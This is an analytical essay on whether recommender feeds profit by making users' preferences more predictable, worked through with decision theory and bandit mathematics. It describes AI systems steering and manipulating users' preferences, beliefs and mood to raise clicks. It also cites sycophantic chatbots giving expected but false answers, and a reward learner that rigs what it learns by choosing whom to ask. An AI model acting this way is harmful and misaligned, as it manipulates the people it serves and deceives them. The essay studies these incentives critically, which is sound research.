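# Making a person more predictable as an investment in future reward

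## What is the claim that a system gains by making its users predictable?

Video sites and social networks use recommender systems, programs that choose which items to show each person. Companies usually build them to raise a measure such as clicks or minutes watched. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that such a program can get more clicks by altering the people it serves than by showing them what they already like to click on. He wrote: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." He reasoned that a feed can more easily find items that a predictable person will click on, and clicks bring in money. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be easier to predict, and he counted the resurgence of fascism among the results.

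A system does not need to be intelligent to do this. In a sentence from the same passage, quoted in Murray's *Algorithms That Change Us*, Russell grants that the algorithms are not particularly intelligent. They are influential because they directly reach billions of people.

Russell has repeated the claim several times since, in different words. Davis (2021), in *‘Yeah, we’re spooked’*, reported him as saying that the algorithms brainwash users until their behaviour becomes more predictable, whereas the book refers to their preferences. He gave a much fuller account in a World Economic Forum podcast soon after his BBC Reith Lectures. He said that a feed gets the most clicks by sending a person a sequence of items that makes them more susceptible to whatever it can send in future. In his account, the feed does this because its training maximizes the long-term rate of clicking, which leads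 it to make people more predictable. He thought that the companies had not intended this. He was also more careful about the evidence than he had been in the book. The companies keep the data to themselves, and he called what outsiders could analyse suggestive but not conclusive.

The core claim has not changed since 2019, but the podcast adds a detail missing from the book, which is how far ahead the feed's objective reaches. A feed that maximizes clicks on tonight's item alone has no reason to change anyone, because the change would bring more clicks only later. The podcast also uses the word "susceptible", which introduces the separate idea of being easy to please. A person who will click on anything is easy to please, while someone who always clicks on cookery videos and never on anything else is predictable but may be rather hard to please. Quanta Magazine had already written, in a January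 2020 profile of Russell, that YouTube's algorithm amplified people's impulses and so made them easier to satisfy. The two ideas have appeared together ever since, although a system could act on either without the other.

Russell again focused on predictability in an interview with the Foresight Institute. According to getAbstract's summary, *Human Compatible AI*, steadily showing people slightly more extreme content moves them, over weeks and months, to positions where they are highly predictable. The summary links this to a mathematical result that hard optimization of an incomplete objective pushes whatever the objective leaves out to extreme values. If that result applies to feeds, it would explain why people's views end up far from where they began, but not, by itself, why they end up predictable.

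Russell makes a different complaint about chatbots in ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, an Estonian interview that took place more than five years after the 2020 edition of his textbook. He objects that training by feedback makes them ingratiating, so that they give the answer a person expects even when it is false. This kind of flattery earns reward without changing the person.

### The argument in four premises

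Suppose a video feed plays one video each evening to one viewer, Ruth. The feed's *reward* is the number that its makers built or trained it to make large. Here, the reward is 1 if Ruth watches to the end and 0 if she doesn't. The feed's *policy* is the rule that uses Ruth's history on the site to choose each evening's video. Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods that improve a policy by trial and error. The program tries various choices, and training makes it repeat those that lead to more reward more often.

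How much the later evenings count depends on the *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1. A reward tomorrow counts γ times as much as the same reward tonight, a reward the day after counts γ² times as much, and so on, so the feed maximizes

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is tonight's reward. With γ at 0 only tonight matters, and the system is *myopic*. A *long-horizon* system has a γ close to 1.

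In an example with invented numbers, Ruth wants cookery on half of her evenings and football on the other half, in no order that the feed can detect. She finishes a video only when it is the kind she wants, so the feed earns an average of 0.5 an evening whichever kind it plays. It also has a documentary about a cookery school that she would finish only one time in ten, but even the opening minutes would leave her wanting cookery on nine evenings out of ten from then on.

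A myopic feed never plays the documentary, because its immediate reward of 0.1 is less than the 0.5 from carrying on as before. A long-horizon feed compares 0.5/(1−γ), the value of carrying on as before, with 0.1 + 0.9γ/(1−γ), the value of playing the documentary tonight and cookery videos from then on. The documentary wins whenever γ is above 0.5. With γ at 0.9, the documentary plan is worth 8.2 and carrying on is worth 5. The feed gains because it misses less often, not because Ruth enjoys a cookery video more than she used to. No real video does so much in one evening, and in the podcast Russell describes hundreds of small nudges a day.

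The general argument needs four premises:

1. The system earns reward over many steps, and its objective counts the later ones.
2. Its choices change what the person prefers.
3. A predictable person yields more reward per step than an unpredictable one.
4. Training or planning finds this fact and uses it.

The system therefore has an incentive to *steer* the person, which means changing their preferences to ones that are easier to predict. It could also reduce its uncertainty by *learning*, which means observing the person without changing them. The premises do not show that steering works better than learning, that it gains more clicks than it loses along the way, or that making someone more predictable yields more reward than changing them in other ways. Russell therefore claims too much when he calls changing the user "the solution", since the premises establish only that it is one source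 of gain among several.

Whether real feeds count the later steps depends on how they are built. In an interview published by Sentinel, Ivan Vendrov describes the usual design, in which a company trains a model to predict whether a person would click on a video, how long they would watch it and whether they would click through any ads, and the system uses these predictions to pick a handful of items. A feed that ranks items by these predictions alone is myopic. It may still change Ruth, but its calculations give it no credit for doing so. There are exceptions, such as Facebook's experiments with reinforcement learning to adjust its notifications. A company can also select for long-term effects through testing. If it runs two versions of a myopic feed for three months and keeps the one with more viewing at the end, it has selected for whatever that version did to its viewers.

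A feed can plausibly shift what people want, but the effect is hard to measure. Franklin (2022), in slides on how recommenders shape preferences, cites an experiment by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) in which experimenters secretly altered people's answers, and the people often changed their views to match the altered answers. Stated views can evidently change quickly when people are deceived in this way. But a feed works quite differently, so studies that follow what people watch and listen to over months or years are more relevant.

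The link between predictability and reward is partly arithmetic, as with Ruth's evenings, and partly commercial. If she tires of cookery and closes her account, the platform has lost by making her predictable. Determining whether such losses outweigh the gains requires data on how long people stay and how much revenue they bring in.

The evidence on whether a system would find the strategy comes mostly from models so far. CITRIS, a research institute of the University of California, reports that Anca Dragan's laboratory at Berkeley, working with Micah Carroll, Russell and others, found that certain recommender systems manipulate users' preferences, beliefs and mood. The team also proposed a way for companies to choose algorithms that keep users' preferences closer to how they would have developed naturally. In the podcast, Russell bases his claim on his group's mathematical models, not on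 records from a platform. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, Freitas-Groff (2021) accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but doubted that the gain is large enough for present algorithms to detect.

Russell's account of a feed as a learner that might manipulate its audience had a precedent in *Unknowable Manipulators* (Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter, 2017), which framed the feed as a reinforcement learning problem. The state includes an estimate of the user's mental state, each action is a piece of content, and the policy chooses content based on the state to increase long-run reward. Google had used such methods to train a program on an Atari boxing game, and the program learned to guarantee victory by trapping its opponent in a corner. *Unknowable Manipulators* warned that a feed might find an equivalent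 weakness in people.

Their examples involve hidden, indirect influence, such as a bar owner giving out free, heavily salted snacks. A feed that sells advertising for energy drinks might learn to show a student content that wears her out, or over a longer period might disturb her sleep. This example includes three of the four premises in some form: the long horizon, the effect on the person and the discovery by training. The fourth, predictability as a goal, is missing. The feed gains because the student becomes more tired and so more willing to buy, and it uses her existing predictable habits to tire her. Russell added the idea that the influence could produce predictability itself.

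### Wanting, believing and clicking

A person's clicks can become easier to predict without any change in their preferences. Freitas-Groff gives the example of a new channel. Say Ruth has always liked watching people repair old tools but doesn't know that anyone makes videos of it. The feed shows her a channel that does, and for the next two months she clicks on nearly every video in the series. Such introductions can increase the reward of a long-horizon feed, especially when the channel has a long back catalogue. But the feed has only changed Ruth's belief about what there is to watch, and she would have clicked just as much if a friend had told her about the channel. Freitas-Groff reads Russell as claiming that algorithms change what people want while their surroundings, including their information, stay the same.

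In practice, introducing someone to a subject may also change their taste. After forty videos, Ruth may care about hand planes in a way she did not before.

People can also behave in ways that reflect neither what they want nor what they believe. When the next video starts automatically, it is very easy to predict what Ruth will watch, whatever she would have chosen. Albanie and colleagues cite the finding from behavioural psychology that unpredictable rewards are the most effective way to manipulate an animal, and note that casinos use surprise rewards to keep gamblers playing through a losing streak. A viewer conditioned this way may open the app at ten every night while wishing she didn't.

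The feed's data may not distinguish these cases. Russell says in the podcast that, to the algorithm, a person is simply a click history, a record of what the feed offered and whether the person clicked. A policy that raises clicks by informing Ruth receives the same reward as one that raises them by changing her tastes or forming a habit. So a platform's records may show that people's clicks have become more predictable without showing that anyone's preferences have changed. To find out whether preferences have changed, a researcher would have to hold fixed what people know and what options they have.

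### Narrower, steadier, more alike, more extreme

Even when preferences do change, writers on the subject treat several descriptions of the change as equivalent. A hypothetical user, Ruth, likes six subjects equally: cookery, football, running, old films, gardening and tool repair. She never wants the same subject two evenings in a row, and each of the other five is equally likely to come next. A feed that knows all this still guesses right only one time in five.

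*Narrowing* means that a person comes to like a smaller range of things. Say that Ruth loses interest in everything except cookery, football and old films, and the feed now predicts her choices correctly half the time. She still wants something different every evening, so her preferences are no steadier than before. If other viewers have dropped different subjects, she is no more like them. The cookery she enjoys is also as mild as ever.

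*Stabilizing* means that one person's preferences change less from one time to the next. Here Ruth is still interested in all six subjects over the year, but she stays with each one for a month before moving to another. The feed shows her the wrong subject on about three evenings a month, while it searches for the new one, and the right subject on the rest.

*Homogenizing* makes different people more alike. Ruth gives up tool repair for true crime, which most other viewers already watch. She still has six subjects and still switches every evening, so even with a long record of her viewing, a feed can predict her next subject no more than one time in five. The gain is in predicting new users, because the more alike people are, the more other people's viewing reveals about someone who joined this morning.

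A person's tastes can become more extreme without becoming easier to predict. Quanta Magazine repeats a researcher's report that YouTube videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons, and videos about vegetarianism to videos about veganism. That report is about what the site recommended and gives little evidence of what viewers came to want. If Ruth's taste did follow the recommendations, she would want ultramarathons on her running evenings, but the other five subjects would stay as they were and the feed would still be right one time in five. Extremeness helps the feed only if extreme people are also easier to predict, which is why Russell needed his remark about political views as a separate factual claim.

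Franklin's slides show how easily becoming more predictable can be confused with becoming more like other users. Under a heading about users becoming homogeneous, they state that a narrow selection of content makes users more predictable, and that this favours the system's owners even where nobody intended it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's June 2022 summary of Russell's podcast describes people specializing in particular streams of content and growing apart from those who specialize in others. In both accounts, each person's range of content narrows, but users become more alike in Franklin's and less alike in the Institute's summary. A study that found users converging would therefore support the first account and count against the second.

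## Why does uncertainty about a person's preferences cost reward?

Russell's argument works only if a predictable person yields more reward per step than an unpredictable one. For a single choice, we can calculate the difference exactly, using mathematics that statisticians and economists developed starting around 1950 to decide what a test or forecast is worth.

### One choice between two videos

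Suppose that Ruth's feed has to play her one video tonight. Write θ for what she prefers, a for the video, and r(a, θ) for the reward from playing a to someone with preference θ. The feed cannot observe θ. It has only a belief p, which assigns a probability to each preference she might have. The best it can do is to work out the average reward of each video under that belief and play the one with the highest average. This gives the attainable reward:

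V(p) = max over a of E[r(a, θ)]

If the feed could observe θ before choosing, it would play the best video for each preference. Its average reward would then be the *ceiling*:

E[max over a of r(a, θ)]

The two formulas contain the same operations in a different order. For V, the feed picks one video and averages the reward over everything Ruth might want. For the ceiling, it picks a separate video for each thing she might want, then averages. The *cost of uncertainty* is the ceiling minus V(p). Frankel and Kamenica (2019) give this formula in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* and note that it is also called the "expected value of perfect information". The cost is never negative, because when θ is known the feed can still play the video it would have played otherwise.

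Suppose A is a cookery video and B is a football video. A match earns 1 and a miss earns 0, and Ruth prefers A with probability 0.6. Playing A earns 0.6 on average and playing B earns 0.4, so V is 0.6. An informed feed would always match and earn the ceiling of 1. Uncertainty therefore reduces the average reward by 0.4. If the probability were 0.9, V would be 0.9 and the loss only 0.1. So a change in Ruth that raised the probability from 0.6 to 0.9 would increase the feed's average reward by 0.3 an evening.

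DeGroot points out in *Changes in Utility as Information* that with more than two subjects, and still 1 for a match and 0 for a miss, V is the probability of the most likely subject. Narrower tastes therefore don't always raise V. Suppose Ruth wants cookery on half of her evenings and each of five other subjects, including football, on a tenth of them. She then loses interest in the other four and wants football on those evenings too. Entropy, the usual measure of unpredictability in information theory, falls from about 2.2 bits to 1. But the feed gains nothing, because it plays a single video and the top probability is still one half. Entropy would be the right measure for a forecaster who had to state a probability for every subject and was scored on the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer.

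Some unpredictability reduces reward without making a person's preferences harder to guess. If the phone interrupts one in five of the videos that match Ruth's preferences, a match earns only 0.8 on average. Knowing her preferences perfectly would not recover the loss from this *choice noise*, because it lowers the highest average reward possible.

### Why information never hurts the feed

For any one video, the average reward is a straight-line function of the belief. In the example, as the probability that Ruth prefers A goes from 0 to 1, the reward from A rises from 0 to 1 and the reward from B falls from 1 to 0. The feed always picks the video with the higher average reward, so V follows the higher of the two lines and is shaped like the letter V, with its lowest point at 0.5. In general, V is the upper envelope of a set of linear functions, and any such envelope is convex, according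 to lecture notes from MIT. A straight line drawn between two points on a convex curve never passes below the curve. So if evidence will move the feed's belief to one of two places, the average of V at those places is at least as high as V at its starting belief.

Suppose that the feed first shows Ruth both thumbnails and records where her cursor rests, which is on the video she wants four times in five. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants cookery rises from 0.6 to about 0.86 if the cursor rests on cookery and falls to about 0.27 if it rests on football. In both cases the feed should choose the video the cursor rests on, and it will be right 80 per cent of the time. Recording the cursor therefore raises the attainable reward by 0.2 an evening, from 0.6 to 0.8.

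A cursor that was right only 60 per cent of the time would be worth nothing. Even when it rested on football, cookery would be at least as likely, so switching the feed would not raise the expected reward. Two such readings are worth something if their errors are independent and Ruth's preference has not changed in between. When both point to football, the feed should switch, which raises the attainable reward to 0.648. The value of a little information therefore depends on how well it suits the decision. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) proves that the first small amount of information has positive value if the information is always the best possible for the decision, but almost always has no value if it is always the worst possible.

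A single observation can also lower V. If the feed's belief in cookery is 0.9 and the more reliable cursor then rests on football, the belief drops to 0.69, and V drops with it. DeGroot concludes that a decision-maker should neither regret such an observation nor throw it away. The observation has corrected the feed's estimate that it would earn 0.9 that evening, which was too high. V cannot fall on average over everything the cursor might do.

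The general theory is older than any recommender. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) set out when one experiment is more informative than another, whatever the decision. By a theorem he credits to Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, this is true exactly when the first experiment gives at least as high an average for every continuous convex function of the resulting beliefs. V is convex in every decision problem, so the more informative experiment never gives a lower average V. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, DeGroot (1962) defined the information in an experiment as the expected fall in uncertainty, and suggested that the measure of uncertainty should normally come from the losses in the decision at hand. In 1966, the decision analyst Ronald Howard defined the value of information, which in practical terms is the most a decision-maker should pay to observe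 something before choosing.

These results assume that the same decision-maker receives the information and acts on it. In *The Value of Environmental Information without Control of Subsequent Decisions*, von Winterfeldt, Kavet and colleagues (2012) attribute the rule that information cannot have negative value to this assumption. They point out that in practice one agency often collects the information while others decide. The rule also assumes that the feed's probabilities are right and that watching Ruth does not change her behavior. It covers only the feed's reward, and Ruth may have good reasons for not wanting her cursor recorded.

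### Learning and steering

The feed can lose less reward to uncertainty by learning what Ruth wants or by changing it. *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* (Shachter and Heckerman, 2010) describes the value of clairvoyance, which is what a decision-maker should pay to observe an uncertain quantity, and the value of control or "wizardry", which is what they should pay a hypothetical wizard to set it for them. The feed gets partial clairvoyance when it learns about Ruth's preferences, and it tries to exercise control when it steers them.

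Learning is constrained in a way that steering is not, because the average of the beliefs the evidence might produce, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the present belief. The cursor rests on cookery with probability 0.56, which would raise the feed's belief that Ruth prefers cookery to 0.86, and on football with probability 0.44, which would lower it to 0.27. The average, 0.56 × 0.86 + 0.44 × 0.27, is the present belief of 0.6, apart from rounding. If the feed could expect the evidence to raise its belief, it should have raised the belief already. It can choose an experiment that will leave it much surer of Ruth's preference, but it can't rely on the experiment to show that she prefers cookery. Starting from 0.6, it might learn enough to end at 0.9 in five cases out of eight, but only by ending at 0.1 in the other three, whereas by steering Ruth toward cookery it could reach 0.9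 every time.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) turned this contrast into formal conditions on a learning program in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. Unlike in Ruth's case, where the feed's reward is always a finished video, their program is learning which reward to pursue. In their running example, a child asks a parent which career to aim for. Banking would bring a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. The mother will certainly say banker and the father will certainly say doctor, so the child chooses the answer by choosing whom to ask, even though asking looks like gathering information. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "unriggable" if nothing the program does can shift the expected result. Their stronger condition, "uninfluenceable", requires the answer to depend on facts about the world that the program can't control.

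Statistics may not reveal that a feed has steered its viewers. Suppose a feed has 100 new viewers, 60 of whom want cookery and 40 football. For each viewer, it picks a subject at random, with a 60 per cent chance of cookery, and turns the viewer into a fan of that subject. On average there are still 60 cookery fans and 40 football fans, just as if the feed had only watched, yet about 48 of the 100 have changed sides. If a feed is only learning, its beliefs must average back to the starting point, but they can also do so when it has steered people.

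Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, separate learning from steering with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from each quantity to whatever it affects. They define the value of information only for quantities the decision cannot affect, since a feed cannot observe the result of its choice beforehand. For quantities the decision can affect, they check whether the diagram has a path from the decision, through the quantity, to the reward. In their model of a recommender, such a path runs from the posts, through the user's opinions, to clicks, so the system may have an incentive to influence those opinions. They suggest that it might stir up strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. But the arrows would be the same whether steering Ruth was worth 0.4 an evening or nothing, because, as they acknowledge, the diagrams cannot compare the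 strength of incentives.

In the two-video example, steering Ruth's preference can easily add no reward beyond what learning it would earn. A feed that learns her preference perfectly earns 1, and so does a feed that makes her want cookery without fail. The wizard's extra power to choose her preference doesn't help here because a cookery fan and a football fan bring in the same reward. If learning loses no reward and her preference doesn't change on its own, steering is no better than learning, and it is worse if it takes even one poor evening.

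More generally, the reward equals the ceiling minus the reward still lost to uncertainty. Steering can raise the ceiling if some preferences bring in more reward than others even when the feed knows them perfectly, but that is a reason to make Ruth easy to please rather than predictable. Predictability alone can gain the feed no more than the reward still lost after learning, which is 0.2 an evening with the cursor that is right four times in five.

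Steering can even destroy information. *The Value of Information and Control*, a textbook section, describes a fire-alarm problem in which an agent must decide whether to call for help, and smoke is a sign of fire. If the agent controls the smoke but can't see the fire, its expected utility falls from −22.6 to −23.2, because the smoke is no longer evidence of fire. A feed runs a similar risk when it starts the next video automatically. Ruth finishes more videos, but each one is weaker evidence of what she wanted.

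### When learning is not free

A 0.6 probability that Ruth prefers cookery can mean two things. She may have a fixed favourite that the feed has not yet identified, or she may want cookery on six evenings in ten and football on the rest. Both give the same V and the same loss of reward for tonight's choice, but they differ greatly over a year. If her favourite is fixed, a single cookery video reveals it, since she finishes the video only if she wants cookery. If it varies from evening to evening, the feed can estimate the proportion exactly and still choose wrong four times in ten.

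So the case for making someone predictable depends on uncertainty that observation cannot easily remove. Slow learning is one possible source of such uncertainty. DeGroot gives a formula for the gain from one noisy observation of a quantity with a bell-shaped distribution, when the loss is the squared error. Suppose the feed is estimating what length of video Ruth likes, its initial uncertainty has a variance of 1, and each evening's viewing gives a reading whose error has a variance of 4. The expected gain is 0.2 from the first evening, about 0.13 from the second and about 0.10 from the third. After four evenings, half of the original expected loss remains, and reducing it to a tenth takes thirty-six evenings in total.

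Whether thirty-six evenings is a long time depends on the discount factor. With γ at 0.9, about two-thirds of the total weight falls on the first ten evenings, so the feed would collect most of its discounted reward while still rather uncertain about Ruth's preference. With γ close to 1, the early losses hardly affect the total. If Ruth's preference is fixed, slow learning therefore gives the feed only a temporary reason to steer her, which is strongest when the user is new or the system discounts future reward fairly heavily.

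Exploration, or trying things to learn from them, may also reduce immediate reward. Suppose Ruth's favourite is fixed and the feed gives cookery a 0.6 probability of being it. The feed also has a compilation of funny clips that she finishes seven times in ten whatever she prefers. The compilation earns 0.7, which beats cookery tonight, but it reveals nothing about her. Playing cookery gives up 0.1 tonight but reveals her favourite, so the feed earns 1 on every evening afterwards. A myopic feed will play the compilation for ever, while any feed with γ above 0.25 should try the cookery video. A long horizon makes learning attractive for the same reason that it is usually said to make steering attractive. In the textbook's fire-alarm problem, checking for smoke gives up 20 units and brings no direct reward, but the best policy still includes the check when a report comes in.

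Learning a person's tastes by trial and error can lose more reward than changing them. If Ruth has one fixed favourite among a hundred equally likely subjects, and the feed tries them one at a time, it will miss about fifty times on average before it finds the right one. A series of ten documentaries that reliably turned her into a cookery fan would mean only ten misses, even if she finished none of them. This example assumes the feed can change her tastes reliably, which no feed is known to be able to do. It also assumes that the feed has no search box, which would reveal her favourite in one evening.

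Fluctuating preferences are the most promising candidate because the loss of reward they cause may not shrink as the record grows. The documentary about the cookery school was worth showing to Ruth in the earlier example because she switched between cookery and football in no order that the feed could detect. A cue can help. If she wants football only on match days, a fixture list removes the problem. Slowly drifting preferences are an intermediate case, since last week's viewing still helps predict what she wants tonight. Without a cue, the feed can still show her both thumbnails and let her choose. Ruth knows what she feels like watching, so the feed would recover the full reward of 1. Uncertainty therefore reduces reward most for feeds that play one video after another without asking.

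## When does it pay to stabilize a person's preferences instead of tracking them?

When a preference drifts slowly, a feed can either track it or try to slow the drift. For example, suppose the video length Ruth prefers, in units of ten minutes, goes up or down each evening by a random amount with variance q. After each video, the feed gets a measurement of the length she wanted, with error variance r. It must choose the next evening's video before it can observe how her preference has changed, and its loss is the squared difference between the length it picks and the length she wants.

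Statisticians call this a local level model. In the long run the best guess is an average of all past readings, with weights that shrink by a constant factor for each evening that has passed, as *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025) sets out. Write P for the long-run variance of the error in that guess. A new reading cuts the variance from P to P × r/(P + r), and the drift before the next evening adds q. Eventually the cut and the addition cancel out, so P = P × r/(P + r) + q. The positive solution, which also appears in *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026), is

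P = (q + √(q² + 4qr))/2

P is the feed's average loss per evening. The feed would lose nothing if Ruth's taste were always known, so P is also the loss caused by uncertainty about her taste.

Let r be 1, so that a reading is typically wrong by ten minutes, and let q be 1/2, so that her taste typically moves by about seven minutes a night. Then P is 1, because each reading halves the variance and the nightly drift restores it to 1. If something slowed the drift so that q was 1/6, P would fall to 1/2. Old readings would stay useful for longer, and the newest one would get a weight of 1/3 instead of 1/2.

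The feed could achieve the same improvement by watching Ruth more closely. With perfect readings (r = 0) and the original drift, P is again 1/2. Closer watching can't lower P any further, because the formula reduces to P = q when r = 0. Perfect readings show exactly what she wanted last night, but not how her taste has moved since. Only stabilizing her taste can lower P below this limit. With perfect readings and the slower drift, P is 1/6, so stabilizing saves 1/3 an evening when the readings are perfect and 1/2 when they are noisy.

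The floor exists only because the feed has to choose first, and it would disappear if Ruth could choose for herself, as with the two thumbnails.

Some evidence suggests that changeable people are harder for real recommenders to predict. *Are Recommenders Self-Aware?* (2025) grouped users by how dissimilar the consecutive items in their histories were, and the recommender's uncertainty was noticeably lower for the steadiest group. The comparison left out the most changeable quarter of users because their results were unstable. It also measured uncertainty, not clicks or revenue.

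### Pushing someone is not the same as steadying them

Ordinary persuasion doesn't slow the drift. Suppose a run of long films makes Ruth want videos ten minutes longer, and the feed knows the size of this effect. It adds ten minutes to its guess, and its error stays the same size. Pushing her back every evening towards a fixed length, and always playing that length, would do no better. The feed can't aim the push more accurately than it could have aimed the guess, so it would still lose P.

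Control engineers have a general result of this kind, the separation of estimation from control. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), the separation is exact for a linear system with Gaussian noise and a quadratic loss, but it can fail if the system is nonlinear or if actions affect what the controller can observe. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) uses an older term, "no dual effect", for the case where past actions don't affect the estimation error. So the feed makes her more predictable only if its videos do more than shift her taste by a known amount. They might make her less responsive to other influences on her taste, or draw her towards videos where her viewing reveals more about what she wants.

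The feed could also make Ruth easier to predict without making her steadier. *Learning stochasticity* (2025) gives a more general formula for a quantity that keeps returning towards an average. If her taste moved halfway back each evening to a usual length that the feed knew, then with q at 1/2 and r at 1 the loss would be about 0.59 instead of 1. But the variance of the change in her taste from one evening to the next would rise from 1/2 to 2/3. With perfect readings, the loss would still be q.

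### How much the feed can afford to spend

Suppose that the feed can pay a one-off cost K tonight, in the same units as its loss, and save S on every later evening. Those savings are worth γS + γ²S + …, which adds up to γS/(1−γ). Stabilizing therefore pays if

K < γS/(1−γ)

In the example, S is 1/2. The feed can sacrifice up to 4.5 when γ is 0.9, which is four and a half times its present loss for an evening, but nothing when γ is 0. By the same rule, the cookery-school documentary, which gave up 0.4 once to gain 0.4 on each later evening, was worthwhile only when γ was above 0.5.

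The feed takes time to reach its new long-run loss because it starts with the errors it already had, but the condition assumes it gets there at once. After the drift slows, the feed's loss is 0.67 on the first evening, 0.57 on the second and 0.53 on the third, and it then approaches 0.5. Allowing for this delay lowers the limit from 4.5 to about 4.3 at γ = 0.9, which hardly matters here but would matter more for a feed with a short horizon.

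Fading matters much more. In the simulations of *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), users who gradually clicked less always came back to their innate opinion, while users who kept clicking at a fixed rate ended furthest from it. Those results concern opinions and not the speed of drift, but a steadier taste might wear off in a similar way. If a fraction d of the saving survives from each evening to the next, the limit on K becomes γS/(1−γd). With S at 1/2, the most that the feed can afford to spend is:

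| Discount factor γ | Saving never fades | 95% survives each evening | 30% survives each evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 8.3 | 0.70 |

A long horizon adds little when the effect fades quickly. In the last column, even a feed with γ very close to 1 could give up only about 0.71 in reward without a net loss.

### When the favourite switches among many options

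Most feeds have to learn which of many kinds of video a person wants now, but they get feedback only on the one they played. Researchers call this a bandit problem and measure performance by *regret*, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option for the person's current preference. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, proved a limit on regret when the best option keeps changing.

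One version of the theorem covers Thompson sampling, a widely used method that chooses each option with the probability that it is currently the best, given the data so far. If the feed gives cookery a 60 per cent chance of being Ruth's favourite tonight, it shows cookery with probability 0.6 and otherwise something else. Showing her other things lets it detect when her favourite has changed.

The limit depends on the *entropy rate* of the best option, which is how much new uncertainty the best option produces at each step, given its past. If it never changes, or changes on a known schedule, the entropy rate is zero. The average regret per step is at most

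σ√(2 × number of options × entropy rate)

where σ measures how noisy the rewards are. A value of 1/2 is large enough for any reward between 0 and 1.

The proof uses the fact that, under Thompson sampling, the square of an evening's expected regret is at most 2σ² times the number of options times the information the evening yields about which options are best. Over all evenings, the feed cannot gain more information than there is uncertainty in the whole sequence of best options. The average uncertainty per evening in that sequence is the entropy rate, so a low entropy rate allows only a little regret.

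Suppose there are ten options and the best one changes with probability 0.1 each evening, with the other nine equally likely to replace it. The entropy rate is then about 0.545 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms). If the probability of a change drops to 0.01, the entropy rate drops to about 0.078 nats and the bound shrinks by a factor of about 2.6.

I would not read that factor as the fall in the feed's actual loss, because the bound is loose.

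When σ is 1/2, it is 0.62 an evening for the steadier viewer and 1.65 for the more changeable one, although no feed can lose more than 1.

Better feedback would also help. If the feed received data after each evening on how all ten options would have done, the number of options would drop out of Min and Russo's formula, and the bounds would be 0.52 for the changeable viewer and 0.20 for the steady one. Fuller feedback lowers the bound by a factor of 3.2, slightly more than making the viewer change a tenth as often does. With this feedback, a feed that repeated last night's best option would miss one evening in ten with the changeable viewer and one in a hundred with the steady one, so the steadiness would be worth 0.09 an evening. A feed can get part of this feedback by testing several options in quick succession, as *Adaptive Exploration for Latent-State Bandits* (2026) proposes, but the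 tests reduce reward, and their results become outdated as the hidden preference changes.

Min and Russo also give a lower bound. For any number of options, and any average time between changes at least as large as that number, they construct a problem in which every policy has a long-run regret per step of at least

Cσ√(number of options / average time between changes)

where C is a fixed constant. No cleverer method could escape this loss, and making the changes ten times rarer lowers the bound by a factor of about 3.2. But the bound describes a deliberately hard problem, and Ruth may be much easier to follow. Nor does a lower bound on loss prove that influencing her pays, since it leaves open whether the feed can slow her changes and what that would cost.

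A person can change in many ways without making the feed's task harder, because the entropy rate depends only on which option is best. Min and Russo simulated two options whose rewards rose and fell quickly together, while each also varied more slowly on its own. In the run they illustrate, the best option changed only five times in 1,000 periods, and across their simulations the speed of the shared swings made almost no difference to regret. So if Ruth's bad moods make her enjoy every video less, calming them would not make her favourite easier to find.

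Some of the uncertainty also comes from changes in the catalogue. In the Yahoo news records that Min and Russo examined, the pool held 19 to 25 articles, and articles stayed in it for 17.9 hours on average. Even if readers' tastes had never changed, there would still have been uncertainty about which new articles they would click on.

The theorem assumes that the system cannot influence how the person changes, which is its main limit when applied to Russell's argument. Comparing 0.1 with 0.01 therefore means comparing two viewers, one steadier than the other, rather than one viewer before and after steering. If the feed stabilized Ruth once and then stopped influencing her, the theorem would apply to the evenings that followed but would not account for any reward the feed gave up to stabilize her.

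When someone's preferences change too fast to follow, the feed can also settle for options that are good enough. Min and Russo extend their theorem to this case, for example to a system that switches only when its current option falls too far behind the best. Being able to settle reduces the benefit of stabilizing preferences. Suppose the feed can show the compilation of funny clips, which gives a reward of 0.7 whatever Ruth wants. Showing the documentary now loses 0.6 tonight instead of 0.4 and gains only 0.2 on each later evening, so it is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.75.

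### Bandits whose choices change the person

Several recent papers assume instead that the system can influence preferences. Choi, Sattar and colleagues (2025), in *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics*, studied a system whose choices move a hidden state, such as a user's taste, and whose reward depends on how well each choice fits that state. The system first acts at random to estimate how its choices affect later rewards, then plans its choices for the remaining steps and sticks to the plan. Its total regret over T steps grows roughly as T^(2/3), so the regret per step shrinks towards zero. Hwang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics*, improved this to roughly √T by revising the plan after each block of steps. For 10,000 steps, T^(2/3) is about 464 and √T is 100, though actual regret also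 depends on constants and logarithms.

In this model, a system can learn to steer someone whose responses it did not know beforehand. It gains reward by moving the person's taste to where its later choices bring more reward, not by making the person more predictable. The random part of the drift averages to zero, so it drops out of the expected reward of any sequence fixed in advance. Both papers measure regret against the expected reward of such a sequence, and reducing the randomness would not raise that standard. Both papers also assume that the effect of each choice fades over time. In simulations without human users, Hwang and colleagues found that revising the plan helped most when the effects faded slowly.

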